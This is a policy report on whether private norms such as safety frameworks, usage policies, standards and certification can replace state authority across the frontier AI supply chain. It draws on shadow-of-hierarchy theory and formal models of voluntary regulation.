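# Can private norms replace state authority in governing the frontier AI supply chain?

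## The AI supply chain and the rules that bind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No company produces such a model entirely by itself. Before a developer trains a model, firms design and make chips, supply data, run data centres and rent out computing power. After training, hosting platforms and application builders make the model available to users. Together, the developer and these other organisations make up the AI supply chain.

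Companies along the chain set conditions for one another and for their customers. A cloud company may want to know who a customer is before renting out thousands of chips, and a developer may forbid customers to write malware with its model. Standards organisations, industry bodies and civil-society groups add further rules. These organisations are all non-state norm-setters, meaning that they set rules and expect others to follow them but cannot make law. Whether their rules can replace state authority over frontier AI is a practical question, because binding law in this field is new and covers only part of the chain.

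In this report, private norms replace state authority when they achieve what binding law would achieve, without any state threat to sustain them. Good conduct alone does not prove replacement, because a company may follow a private rule only under a credible threat that the state will impose its own rules if private actors do not act. Political scientists call the state's power to make and enforce binding rules "hierarchy", and a company that complies because of this threat is acting in the "shadow of hierarchy".

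### From chips to applications

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, describes a hardware supply chain that begins with chip designers and manufacturers, which rely on specialised suppliers of materials and equipment. These firms can withhold chips from a customer. Demand often exceeds supply, so even a lower place in the queue can hurt. The firms have less leverage after delivery, because they can refuse further orders from a customer accused of diverting chips but cannot easily recover the chips it already has. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major customer of the chip designer Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted advanced chips to China.

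Data-centre operators fit the chips into racks of servers and connect them to power and networks. Compute providers, such as cloud companies, then rent out this computing power to developers, who use it to train and run AI models. A compute provider can withhold access to the machines. Unlike a chip seller, it keeps this ability for as long as the customer depends on it, because the hardware never leaves its buildings. It can also require a know-your-customer check, which verifies who the customer is and what the service is for.

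Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use computing power and data to train models. A developer can keep a model to itself, sell access to it through servers it controls, or publish the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). A developer that sells access can close an account, remove a function or block a type of request. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can run the model without asking, and the developer can control how they use it only through licence terms and the courts.

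Developers also hold information that later layers need. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, widen the gap in knowledge between the company that trained the model, the company that built a system on it and the organisation that uses the system.

Hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face, the best known, store and distribute models. A platform can refuse to list a model, take it down, or make users accept conditions before they download it, but it cannot delete copies already on other people's computers. Application builders, who come last in the supply chain, put a model inside a product, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service chatbot, and can withhold accounts and features from users.

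According to the OECD, each layer of the supply chain often has only a few suppliers, firms increasingly operate at several layers, and investment ties between them are growing. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents out computing power and trains its own Gemini models. When one company occupies three layers, a rule between those layers is just internal policy, and there is no outside supplier that could refuse service. Shared ownership raises a related problem, because a compute provider with a stake in a developer would lose both rental income and investment value by cutting that developer off.

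### Norms, standards, contracts, licences and laws

These conditions differ in who has to follow them and what happens to someone who does not, though people often call them all "rules".

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct. The best example in frontier AI is the practice of publishing a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The New York State Legislature found in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice. It made disclosure compulsory because, it said, not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. These findings are the legislature's case for its own bill, not a measurement, but they describe a private norm that existed and fell short. A norm can also take the form of a voluntary commitment,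 a public promise that no law requires a company to make. One example is the AI Pact, described on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, in which companies promise to meet key duties of the EU's AI law.

Technical standards are written specifications that let different people check a product or process in the same way. ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023, lists requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Standards are voluntary unless a customer or a law requires them, but laws also rely on them, sometimes heavily. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the matching standards were late (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

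A usage policy is the set of contract terms or licence clauses by which a supplier limits what customers may do with its product. Most usage policies work as contracts, which bind the parties who agreed to them and let one party go to court if the other breaks them. A typical clause forbids users of an image generator to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. EU lawmakers have judged this private rule insufficient, and since 2 December 2026 EU law has banned AI systems that produce such pictures, including general-purpose tools that foreseeably produce them and lack reliable safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) notes that usage restrictions are only one safeguard among several, so a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that it had done enough.

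A private licence is an owner's permission to use something, with conditions attached. Meta released its Llama 3 models in 2024 under a licence that let most people use and adapt them free of charge but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A government licence differs because the activity itself is unlawful without one. New York comes close to requiring such a licence, since from 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must provide information but does not need approval for each model.

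A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it, as with the RAISE Act's duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The categories also overlap, because the state can enforce rules that a company writes for itself. Under the same act, a large developer must describe how it builds national and international standards and industry best practices into its framework, and it faces a penalty if it fails to comply with that framework. One drawback is that a developer with a vague framework has fewer commitments to breach.

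### Binding law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must also identify and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to comply, and providers that do not sign it must meet the same obligations another way.

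Enforcement began a year after the duties took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, its AI Office sent providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models the first formal requests for information, Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems with it.

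Few people hold these strong powers. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the new enforcement team has 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The delay to the AI Act moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 or later, but did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

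The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that industry and its critics were still arguing in early December over whether Congress should set a single national framework. The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its sponsors first proposed to bar states from adding new substantive duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of them, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*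 (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to keep the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Federal authority is much more visible at the top of the chain, where export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips. These controls do not cover how developers test their models.

Three states have filled some of the gap. Only one of their frontier AI laws is in force, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Under this design, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), companies choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. In September 2026 California added rules on who may audit AI systems, but no developer needs an audit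 to do business in the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois's SB 315 also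 takes effect in 2027 and, unlike the other two, requires independent audits.

Most other governments have written about general-purpose AI without binding its developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) coded the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found are in binding law, and none of the nineteen jurisdictions outside the EU requires a model developer to have its model evaluated.

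EU law might indirectly protect people in those countries, and Schwab and colleagues give arguments for and against this. The argument against is that a provider can write full documentation for European customers and minimal documentation for everyone else at little extra cost, because the model is the same. The argument for is that the measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so they take effect in every market where a signatory offers it. Which argument is right depends on how much of compliance is paperwork and how much changes the model. For frontier models, the argument for indirect protection looks stronger, at least where a measure alters training or built-in safeguards.

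"Without strong state regulation" therefore describes a situation in which statutes exist but mostly require developers to disclose what they do, leave much of the content of safety measures to the companies, and depend on enforcement that has barely started. These statutes also cover the supply chain unevenly. The RAISE Act's framework and reporting duties apply to developers, but not to a company that only rents out the computing power for a training run. Gardhouse and colleagues list model providers, system providers and deployers as the parties with obligations under the EU's act, and that list doesn't include chip makers or compute providers. At those upper layers, private rules operate without an AI safety statute of this kind.

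### Six tests for a private rule

Whether a private rule can replace a law depends on whether it covers every relevant actor, sets strict enough requirements, includes monitoring, penalizes violations, holds up under commercial pressure, and is accepted by those it affects. The fair comparison is with existing laws, which also fail some of these tests.

Coverage matters most where a single actor could cause the harm, because the care taken by other developers would not prevent it. A private rule covers only those who sign it and those who buy from a signatory. Statutes also have gaps. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

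How much a rule should demand is more open to dispute. The California State Assembly's analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of law, arguing that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Either way, SB 53 is a modest standard, and a private rule could match it and still require too little for the risk.

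Monitoring requires that someone outside the company can find out what it did. Published documents provide only part of that information. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Private monitors are in a weaker position because they see only what a contract entitles them to see or what the company chooses to show.

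Private actors can impose heavier sanctions than some state laws do. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, New York's maximum penalty for a first violation would amount to 0.2% of that revenue. A compute provider would do far more damage by switching off the company's servers, but it is unclear whether it would do this to a paying customer.

The fifth test addresses that doubt. A rule survives commercial pressure if its maker keeps to it when a rival drops the same rule or a large customer threatens to leave. Laws can also weaken under pressure. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter, notice-based version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the Act by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a legislature has to vote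 publicly to weaken a law, whereas a company can often rewrite its usage policy in an afternoon.

The last test is acceptance by people who had no part in making the rules: users, smaller companies, and the governments of countries affected by models from developers they can neither license nor tax. A standards committee full of industry staff can't claim to represent voters as an elected legislature can, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's part in setting standards under the EU's act could dilute the limits on AI agents. A private body has to earn acceptance in other ways, such as by giving outsiders a vote or publishing its reasons. People who reject its rules have less reason to obey them or to report those who break them.

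## Theories of private rule-making with and without a state behind it

Political scientists have two main explanations for why companies sometimes write and follow rules that cost them money. One is that companies do so because a government might otherwise legislate. The other is that customers, peers or a foreign government can also motivate them where the local state is weak. Either can explain why an AI developer publishes a safety framework, but they predict different outcomes for the framework once the threat of legislation recedes. Almost none of this research concerns AI, so its predictions for the AI supply chain are inferences.

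### How the threat of law works

The idea of a shadow of hierarchy goes back to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. He observed that companies and associations usually negotiate inside a larger structure, in which a government can change the rules, correct the outcome or impose its own. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, describe the shadow as legislative threats or inducements. Legislators may threaten a hostile law or officially recognise a standard that an industry has written.

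Companies need such a push because cooperation is expensive. Börzel (2012) points out in *How Much Statehood Does It Take* that private actors pay the costs of negotiating a rule although they have no public mandate to do so. Suppose five AI developers consider a common test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Each would have to lend specialists, reveal information about its models and perhaps delay a release after a bad result, while most of the benefit would go to the public. Managers who worry about the danger could still decide that the test was not their company's responsibility.

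If legislators credibly threaten to act, a developer that does nothing may face a statute that costs more than the test and is written without the industry's help. According to Börzel, this threat can lead companies to accept an agreement closer to the common good than they otherwise would. Héritier and Lehmkuhl stress that the threat is a matter of probability, since a company's response depends on how likely legislators are to act and what they would enact. A company might therefore respond less to a mild law that is almost certain to pass than to a severe law with even odds. Formal models quantify this trade-off.

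The threat of legislation still matters after everyone has signed. A developer could save time by cutting the test short once the publicity has passed, but it has less reason to if legislators can still step in. It could also free-ride, letting its rivals run the test while it shares in the industry's good reputation. An industry association can complain about such a member or expel it, but Börzel notes that associations rarely have sanctions strong enough to deter cheating. She concludes that private actors hardly ever coordinate themselves without a state that could intervene.

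This part of the argument is weaker where the only penalty is a law for the whole industry, because a developer that cheats keeps all of the savings and bears only a share of the consequences. The threat of such a law gives the five developers a common reason to police one another, but an individual developer will be deterred from cheating only if officials can single it out or the other four can punish it.

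Officials can also review what companies have agreed. Five developers might all faithfully run a common test, for example, but have written it so that no model could fail. Börzel considers review most important when companies, professional associations or lobby groups make the rules, because they have no obligation to pursue the public interest.

### What weakens the threat

Héritier and Lehmkuhl borrow two terms from economics, treating the government as a "principal" that hands over a task and the private rule-maker as the "agent" that carries it out. A government may delegate the task formally or simply tolerate what an industry does. It often does so because the industry knows more, which also makes the industry hard to supervise. To keep control, a government can inspect constantly or rely on "fire alarms", meaning outsiders who report trouble. The EU AI Office's reporting channel for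 companies that build on a model is one example.

Several hypotheses follow. Private rules should work better when a government has more instruments of control in use, and a government should have less control in more technically complex fields. Agents should also find it easier to evade their duties when they are well organised and talk to one another. Frontier AI is technically complex, which should weaken government control. An industry body could help developers agree on safety rules, but it would also help them present a united front to officials.

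A government's threat to legislate is less credible when the government is divided. In European environmental policy, one department of the European Commission wanted legislation and another preferred self-regulation by industry, and Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that this disagreement weakened the threat. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, adds that a government struggles to pass costly rules when many actors hold a veto, and that companies doubt it will be able to enforce a bargain when majorities are unstable. Both problems give US developers reason to discount the threat of a federal AI bill.

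But division does less damage if each part of a government can act alone. In European energy policy, the Commission could threaten companies under its energy powers and, separately, under its competition powers, which Héritier and Lehmkuhl call a double shadow. US states create a similar second threat in AI. California and New York legislated while Congress was still debating, so a developer that ignored the federal threat still faced a state one. A federal law that barred states from adding duties would remove the state threat, even if it imposed few duties of its own.

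A government may also hesitate to use a power it clearly has. In the European social dialogue, where employers and trade unions negotiate labour rules, the Commission could decline to endorse an agreement it disliked. This power gave it little influence in practice, because using it would have damaged the dialogue's credibility. An agency that depends on developers for voluntary access to unreleased models would face the same difficulty, because if it punished one developer, the others might stop cooperating.

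### The case for a medium shadow

In a 2010 paper, Börzel argues that private governance is most likely under a "medium" shadow of hierarchy, meaning a moderate threat that the state will impose rules itself. This is because both companies and the government have to want the arrangement. As the state's power to impose rules grows, companies become more willing to cooperate, since they have more to fear from refusing. Governments become less willing, since cooperation reduces their autonomy and they could simply issue an order.

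Very weak governments also stay away because they fear capture. A regulator with few experts can't easily tell whether a company's proposal serves the public. It also can't take back a task the company does badly, because it couldn't do the task in the first place. As a state gets weaker, private governance therefore becomes more necessary but less likely to emerge.

The EU's regime for general-purpose models, which combines fines with a voluntary code, looks like a medium shadow, and its small enforcement team has good reason to draw on developers' knowledge. The claim is too easy to apply, though, because Börzel's lines are a sketch without units or data, and almost any arrangement that works can count as a medium shadow after the fact.

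The claim is also about whether companies and governments will work together, not whether their rules are strict. Börzel warns that companies that must pay for a rule may bargain it down to the lowest common denominator. Still, if she is right about the direction of the effect, fewer private rules would work as the state retreated, and private norms would complement state authority but replace it poorly.

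### Four stand-ins for the threat of law

Contrary to that conclusion, companies do sometimes govern where states are too weak to threaten anyone. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that other pressures, which they call functional equivalents, can replace the threat, and that researchers had consistently overlooked them.

Börzel and Risse (2015), in *Dysfunctional Institutions, Social Trust, and Governance in Areas of Limited Statehood*, are mainly concerned with "areas of limited statehood", where central authorities cannot implement or enforce their decisions. They apply the term to policy areas as well as territory, and they find such areas in Washington and Berlin as well as Nairobi. The concept can therefore be applied to AI. The United States is a strong state, but chip makers and compute providers have no AI safety statute to follow, so they may behave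 somewhat as they would under a weak state. The comparison is imperfect because these companies know that Congress could regulate them if it chose to.

**The shadow of anarchy** is the prospect that nobody will supply something companies need. If the state can't or won't provide it, a company weighs the burden of doing so itself against the harm of going without. Multinationals in South Africa paid for HIV/AIDS programmes when public health care was inadequate. In the AI supply chain, developers and cloud companies might share warnings about attacks on data centres, or agree on how to protect model weights from theft, because no government does it for them.

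This theory predicts that private rules will get stronger as the prospect of state action fades, which is the opposite of what the shadow of hierarchy predicts. It also predicts that companies will make rules mainly against harms that they bear themselves. The theft of weights hurts the developer that trained the model, so it should attract private rules early. When someone uses the model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner bears the loss and the developer may never hear of it, so the developer has less reason to make rules against such fraud.

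**The external shadow of hierarchy** comes from a foreign government or an international organisation. Börzel describes several forms, ranging from outside powers that administer a territory to home-country laws that apply to a multinational's operations abroad. The EU's AI Act closely resembles these laws because it applies to foreign developers.

If this pressure drives private rules, they should resemble the law of the strictest market a company can't afford to leave. They should change when that law changes, regardless of what the company's home legislature does. The thinnest rules should come from developers with no European business and from compute providers, which the EU's act doesn't cover.

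**The shadow of the market** depends on customers, investors and campaigners. Börzel expects it to work best on companies that have a brand to protect and whose customers are people in wealthy democracies who care how products are made. Such companies sometimes impose standards on their suppliers, or lobby for stricter laws that would keep competitors out. In AI, a bank might refuse to buy a coding assistant unless its developer is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems. The developer might then ask the same of its own suppliers.

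Market pressure should produce stronger rules near the consumer than near the chips. Few people choose a chatbot by the processor it runs on, and a cloud company that has waited months for scarce chips has little leverage to demand rules from the firm that sells them. Buyers are also unlikely to do much about harms they can't see or that fall on someone else. Some customers will even press for weaker rules because they want a model with fewer restrictions.

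The most developed form of market pressure is non-state market-driven governance, which Benjamin Cashore analysed in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002). Campaigners or other non-state groups write a standard, auditors check producers against it, and those that pass may label their goods. Forest certification is the classic example. The authority comes from the supply chain, where each company judges for itself whether to comply, as the Pacific Institute's *Literature Review on Voluntary* (2013) defines it. In *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate* (2007), Bernstein and Cashore consider this the strongest form of private regulation, ahead of alternatives such as corporate social responsibility and ordinary self-regulation.

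An AI version might be a certificate for responsibly trained models, which cloud companies and hosting platforms would check before running or listing a model. A handful of large cloud companies could enforce a label more easily than the thousands of wood merchants in the timber trade. But a label has to stay attached to the product it describes, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can alter them and pass on a version that the original audit doesn't cover.

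**The shadow of the community** is pressure from people whose good opinion a company needs, such as neighbours or others in the same trade. South African mining companies put pressure on one another because one bad operator can lower share prices across the sector. Börzel and Risse explain this kind of governance through trust, which they describe as a deliberate decision not to check whether a partner is keeping its word. Elinor Ostrom's experiments showed that people who know one another can manage a shared resource without strong enforcement. Trust also gives leaders legitimacy, so people follow burdensome decisions without coercion.

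In AI, the community would consist largely of researchers who move between companies, read one another's work and might refuse to join a developer with a bad reputation. Its rules should hold best among a few developers in close contact and weaken as more companies reach the frontier. Börzel and Risse see the same obstacle in divided societies, where people who trust acquaintances find it hard to trust strangers. They think extending that trust depends on a shared identity, which would be hard to establish between American and Chinese developers.

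Trust has another drawback when the possible harm is catastrophic, because a false promise can go unnoticed for longer when people check less. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares ways of governing AI models in use under four political scenarios. It finds industry self-regulation, in which companies rely on reputation, contracts and pressure on one another, the weakest of the four. That scenario rules out three of the methods because they need a trusted outsider to verify what a company attests.

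*Beyond Training* reaches this result partly because it defines the scenario as having no independent certifier. An industry could pay for one, as forestry companies do. In the assessment, the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning contributes more in this scenario than in any other, which is a point in favour of self-regulation.

### Norms that companies come to accept

All four stand-ins rely on a company's calculation of gain and loss. Börzel acknowledged in 2010 that incentives may be enough to make companies sign up, but that lasting compliance requires them to accept the norm as right.

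Scholars of international relations describe how acceptance develops as a "norm life cycle". A norm emerges when committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade others to adopt it, usually from within an organisation. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, for example, began campaigning to protect wounded soldiers after what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859, and he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Once norm entrepreneurs have persuaded a critical mass, the norm "cascades", and others adopt it because they want to seem legitimate, fit in or think well of themselves. In the last stage, they internalise the norm and follow it without debate, as most people now do with women's right to vote.

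The spread of a norm can speed up abruptly. After the campaign for women's suffrage began in earnest in 1848, twenty states gave women the vote by 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. For both women's suffrage and the ban on land mines, the tipping point came when roughly a third of the world's states had adopted the norm, though no theory explains why. Some adopters also matter more than others, so a promise not to use land mines means more from a country that makes them.

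The model describes states, so applying it to companies is an analogy. Publishing safety frameworks looks like a norm that cascaded among major developers and then stalled, since New York's legislators found the practice widespread but its content inconsistent. Whether critical adopters follow a norm matters even more. If eight of ten developers test for dangerous capabilities but the other two build the most capable models, the norm may look secure but has failed in its purpose. Timing is also a problem, because the suffrage norm took eight decades to tip and AI developers release new models several times a year.

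The last stage of the cycle, when people internalise a norm, is the most promising for substitution (the outright replacement of law by private rules). A rule that rests on a threat should weaken when the threat goes, but an internalised norm should survive because engineers and managers no longer treat it as a choice. Professional training is one way to instil such norms, as when doctors learn to put life first.

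Excuses for breaking a norm are evidence of an earlier stage, when actors recognise the norm but do not always follow it. The US government acknowledged the norm against land mines when it felt obliged to explain why it still used them in South Korea. A developer that gives reasons for skipping a promised test similarly acknowledges a norm, while one that says nothing may not recognise it at all. Even at this stage, norm entrepreneurs usually seek states' endorsement, and most norms enter formal rules before they spread widely, although women's suffrage was an exception.

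Jessica Green's work helps identify which private rules could count as evidence of substitution. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, she defines private authority as situations in which non-state actors make rules or set standards that others adopt. In *Rethinking Private Authority*, she distinguishes delegated authority, which a state hands to a private body, from entrepreneurial authority, in which private actors write their own rules and persuade others to follow them. She found that states delegated steadily but on a small scale in environmental treaties of the past fifty years, mostly to help carry the treaties out.

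In the chapter *A Theory of Private Authority*, Green explains private rule-making through supply and demand, and argues that people follow entrepreneurial rules largely because the rule-makers have useful expertise. For example, over 90% of S&P 500 companies now use private accounting standards to report their greenhouse gas emissions. This uptake is impressive, though a company can report its emissions carefully and never cut them. AI developers also have plenty of expertise, and the safety frameworks they first published voluntarily were entrepreneurial rules.

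*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments delegate rule-making to private bodies. A government would license these bodies to write standards for frontier developers, evaluate their models and audit them, and would review each licence periodically. The bodies could choose their methods almost freely, in the hope that competition between them would reveal better ones. Competition might also reward the body that asks least of its clients, so the scheme would depend heavily on the licence reviews to catch lax bodies.

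If this scheme succeeded, it would show that a state can govern AI through private organisations, but not that private rules work without a state. Only entrepreneurial authority that no threat of law had prompted could show that.

### How far the stand-ins depend on a state

Two years after the article with Risse, Börzel argued that all four equivalents need a "consolidated" state somewhere, meaning one that can reliably make and enforce rules. The external shadow plainly depends on one. Markets need some regulation to work, and the customers who punish bad conduct mostly live in countries with functioning governments. Anarchy gives companies a reason to start governing, but on her account an external state has to make them keep their promises. Community pressure works best when local people can take their complaints to a state or an international organisation.

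The argument that communities need a state is the weakest of these. Community pressure works better with a state behind it, but that doesn't show it needs one, and Börzel wrote in 2010 that it did not necessarily rely on one. Börzel and Risse concede in 2015 that the other equivalents to state authority depend on consolidated states, but they treat trust as growing within communities without one. They cite research on Somaliland and Puntland, where local communities fought HIV/AIDS and accepted foreign help without a central state authority. In *Governance Under Anarchy* (2021), they argue that areas of limited statehood can be well governed if people trust one another, accept those who govern and have fair institutions. The best theoretical case for private norms without a state therefore rests on community, which is hard to build in a global industry whose members keep secrets from one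 another.

A private rule can depend on the state without depending on a legislature's threat to pass an AI law. For example, a usage policy needs courts that enforce contracts, and a cloud company's power to cut off a customer needs police and property law to protect its data centre. *Hard Choices, Soft Law* similarly gives governments an indirect role in its chapter on forest certification, as the source of authority for the existing rules around a private scheme. A usage policy that kept criminals from using a model, with no AI law in prospect, would serve the purpose of regulation while relying on ordinary contract law.

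So Börzel's reply allows for substitution through markets and communities, but not through the external shadow. A Californian developer that follows a rule because Brussels might fine it is still responding to state authority, even though the state is not its own.

Real cases will seldom involve only one pressure. Börzel expects the shadows to mix, and sometimes to cancel each other out, as when outside pressure gives a weak government an excuse to neglect its own duties. A country that counts on the EU to supervise AI models, for example, has less reason to hire evaluators. Mixing also makes it hard to tell which pressure caused an outcome. If a developer publishes a safety framework in a month when legislators are debating a bill, a large customer has asked for a framework and a rival has just released one, every theory fits the result. The informative cases are those in which one pressure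 changes while the others stay roughly the same.

### Limiting harm and supplying public goods

Börzel also doubts that companies will take on everything a state does. They accept a duty to limit the harm their own business does more readily than a duty to provide things that benefit everyone. Cutting a factory's pollution, for instance, usually costs far less than building and running a clinic. In her evidence, only the shadow of anarchy led companies to invest heavily in public provision. Even then, they tended to supply "club goods", which benefit only members, such as HIV treatment for employees and their families.

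For AI, this predicts that developers will block requests for malware, and compute providers will check customers, well before either pays for security upgrades at hospitals that face AI-assisted attacks. It also predicts that when companies share something valuable, they will share it within a club. For example, the largest developers might warn one another about a new way around their safeguards, while a small hosting platform finds out only once it is in the news.

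This argument rests on cost, but a frontier developer may find it cheaper to provide a public good than to limit harm from its own product. A large developer can fund a university safety centre, whose research anyone may use, with a small part of its budget. Delaying its best model for six months after a worrying test result would only limit harm from that model, yet the developer could lose its lead and many of its customers. If cost decides, it will fund the public good first and resist the delay, even though a regulator would care most about the delay.

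Private provision also needs someone to check whom it excludes and whom it harms. Börzel counts this among the state's functions, though she warns that state power without the rule of law tends towards despotism. Her example of such harm is a company whose security measures endanger people living nearby. A compute provider could also harm outsiders by refusing every customer from a country it considers risky. This would reduce the provider's own exposure but cut off that country's universities and hospitals, and the provider's customers elsewhere would have little reason to object.

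## Formal models of voluntary rules under threat of law

Suppose a safety test would cost a developer $10 million, a law on the same subject would cost it $40 million, and legislators will drop their bill if the developer runs the test voluntarily. If the bill has a 30% chance of passing, doing nothing has an expected cost of $12 million, so the developer saves money by running the test. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is $8 million, so the developer waits. The break-even point is 25%, which is the cost of the test divided by the cost of the law.

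This developer would not run the $10 million voluntary test to avoid a mild law costing $11 million, even if the law had a 90% chance of passing, because its expected cost is $9.9 million. A law costing $40 million with a 50% chance of passing would justify spending up to $20 million to avoid it. The test also has to remove most or all of the threat. If it only cuts the chance of the $40 million law from 30% to 10%, the developer spends $10 million to save an expected $8 million.

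Suppose five developers face the same 30% threat, and legislators will drop the bill if any four of them run the test. If four have already joined, the threat is gone, so the fifth has no reason to pay $10 million and stays out. If only three others have joined, the next developer's decision determines whether the bill is dropped, so it pays $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $12 million. Four developers therefore take part and one free-rides. Every developer would prefer to be the free rider, and the talks may collapse over which one it will be. An outcome in which nobody takes part is also stable, because a developer that ran the test alone would pay for it and still face the threat.

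The developer that stays out may well be the one with the most dangerous model, and the public would then lose most of the benefit. The other four can prevent this if they can impose a penalty of more than $10 million on an outsider. They may not be able to do so themselves, but a cloud company could by refusing to serve the outsider.

### Giving people less reason to campaign

In these examples the developers take the initial odds of a law as given. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) instead derives the threat of a law from the choices of consumers, who must pay to organise before they can get one. The paper compares a political campaign to a new competitor entering a market. An established firm normally deters a competitor by making entry less profitable, but here firms deter a campaign by treating consumers better, so that a law would add too little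 to be worth campaigning for.

For example, suppose a law would be worth 30 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 12. If the industry does nothing, they campaign and gain 18 overall. If the industry voluntarily gives them something worth 19, a law would add only 11, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so they don't campaign. The voluntary rule is much weaker than the law, but these consumers are slightly better off with it because they avoid the cost of campaigning. People who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign, such as those in other countries, are worse off.

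An industry can also spend on lobbying instead of improving its conduct. If lobbying raises the cost of a successful campaign from 12 to 20, the industry can satisfy consumers with a rule worth 11 instead of 19. A voluntary rule may therefore weaken even though the public wants a law as much as before.

Maxwell and colleagues treat rising membership of conservation groups as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. They also found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership rose, which fits the model. But members may also boycott polluters or complain to neighbours who work for them, so some of the effect could come from market and community pressure.

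A voluntary agreement can also arise because the threat of law is weak. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) models agreements in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier work had treated these agreements as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation. Lyon shows that they may instead be weak tools that a government uses when political opposition rules out a tax. When AI developers sign a voluntary commitment at a government's invitation, the signature alone does not show whether they are pre-empting regulation or the government lacks the political support to impose it.

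### An industry body with a government behind it

Some industries leave enforcement to a self-regulatory organisation, a body they run that sets rules for members and can discipline them. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) ask how hard such a body will look for fraud if it aims to serve its members. Their examples include the National Association of Securities Dealers, the forerunner of FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

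In one model of self-regulation, a client hires an agent to make an investment but can't see how well it did. The agent could report a poor result and keep the difference. The client can discourage this by paying a generous fee for good results, or by relying on the agents' own organisation to investigate poor results and fine agents who cheated. Fines are cheaper for the client but work only if investigations are frequent. The organisation therefore investigates rarely, which forces clients to pay high fees to keep agents honest. Although its members compete with one another, their control over enforcement gives them much of the market power of a cartel.

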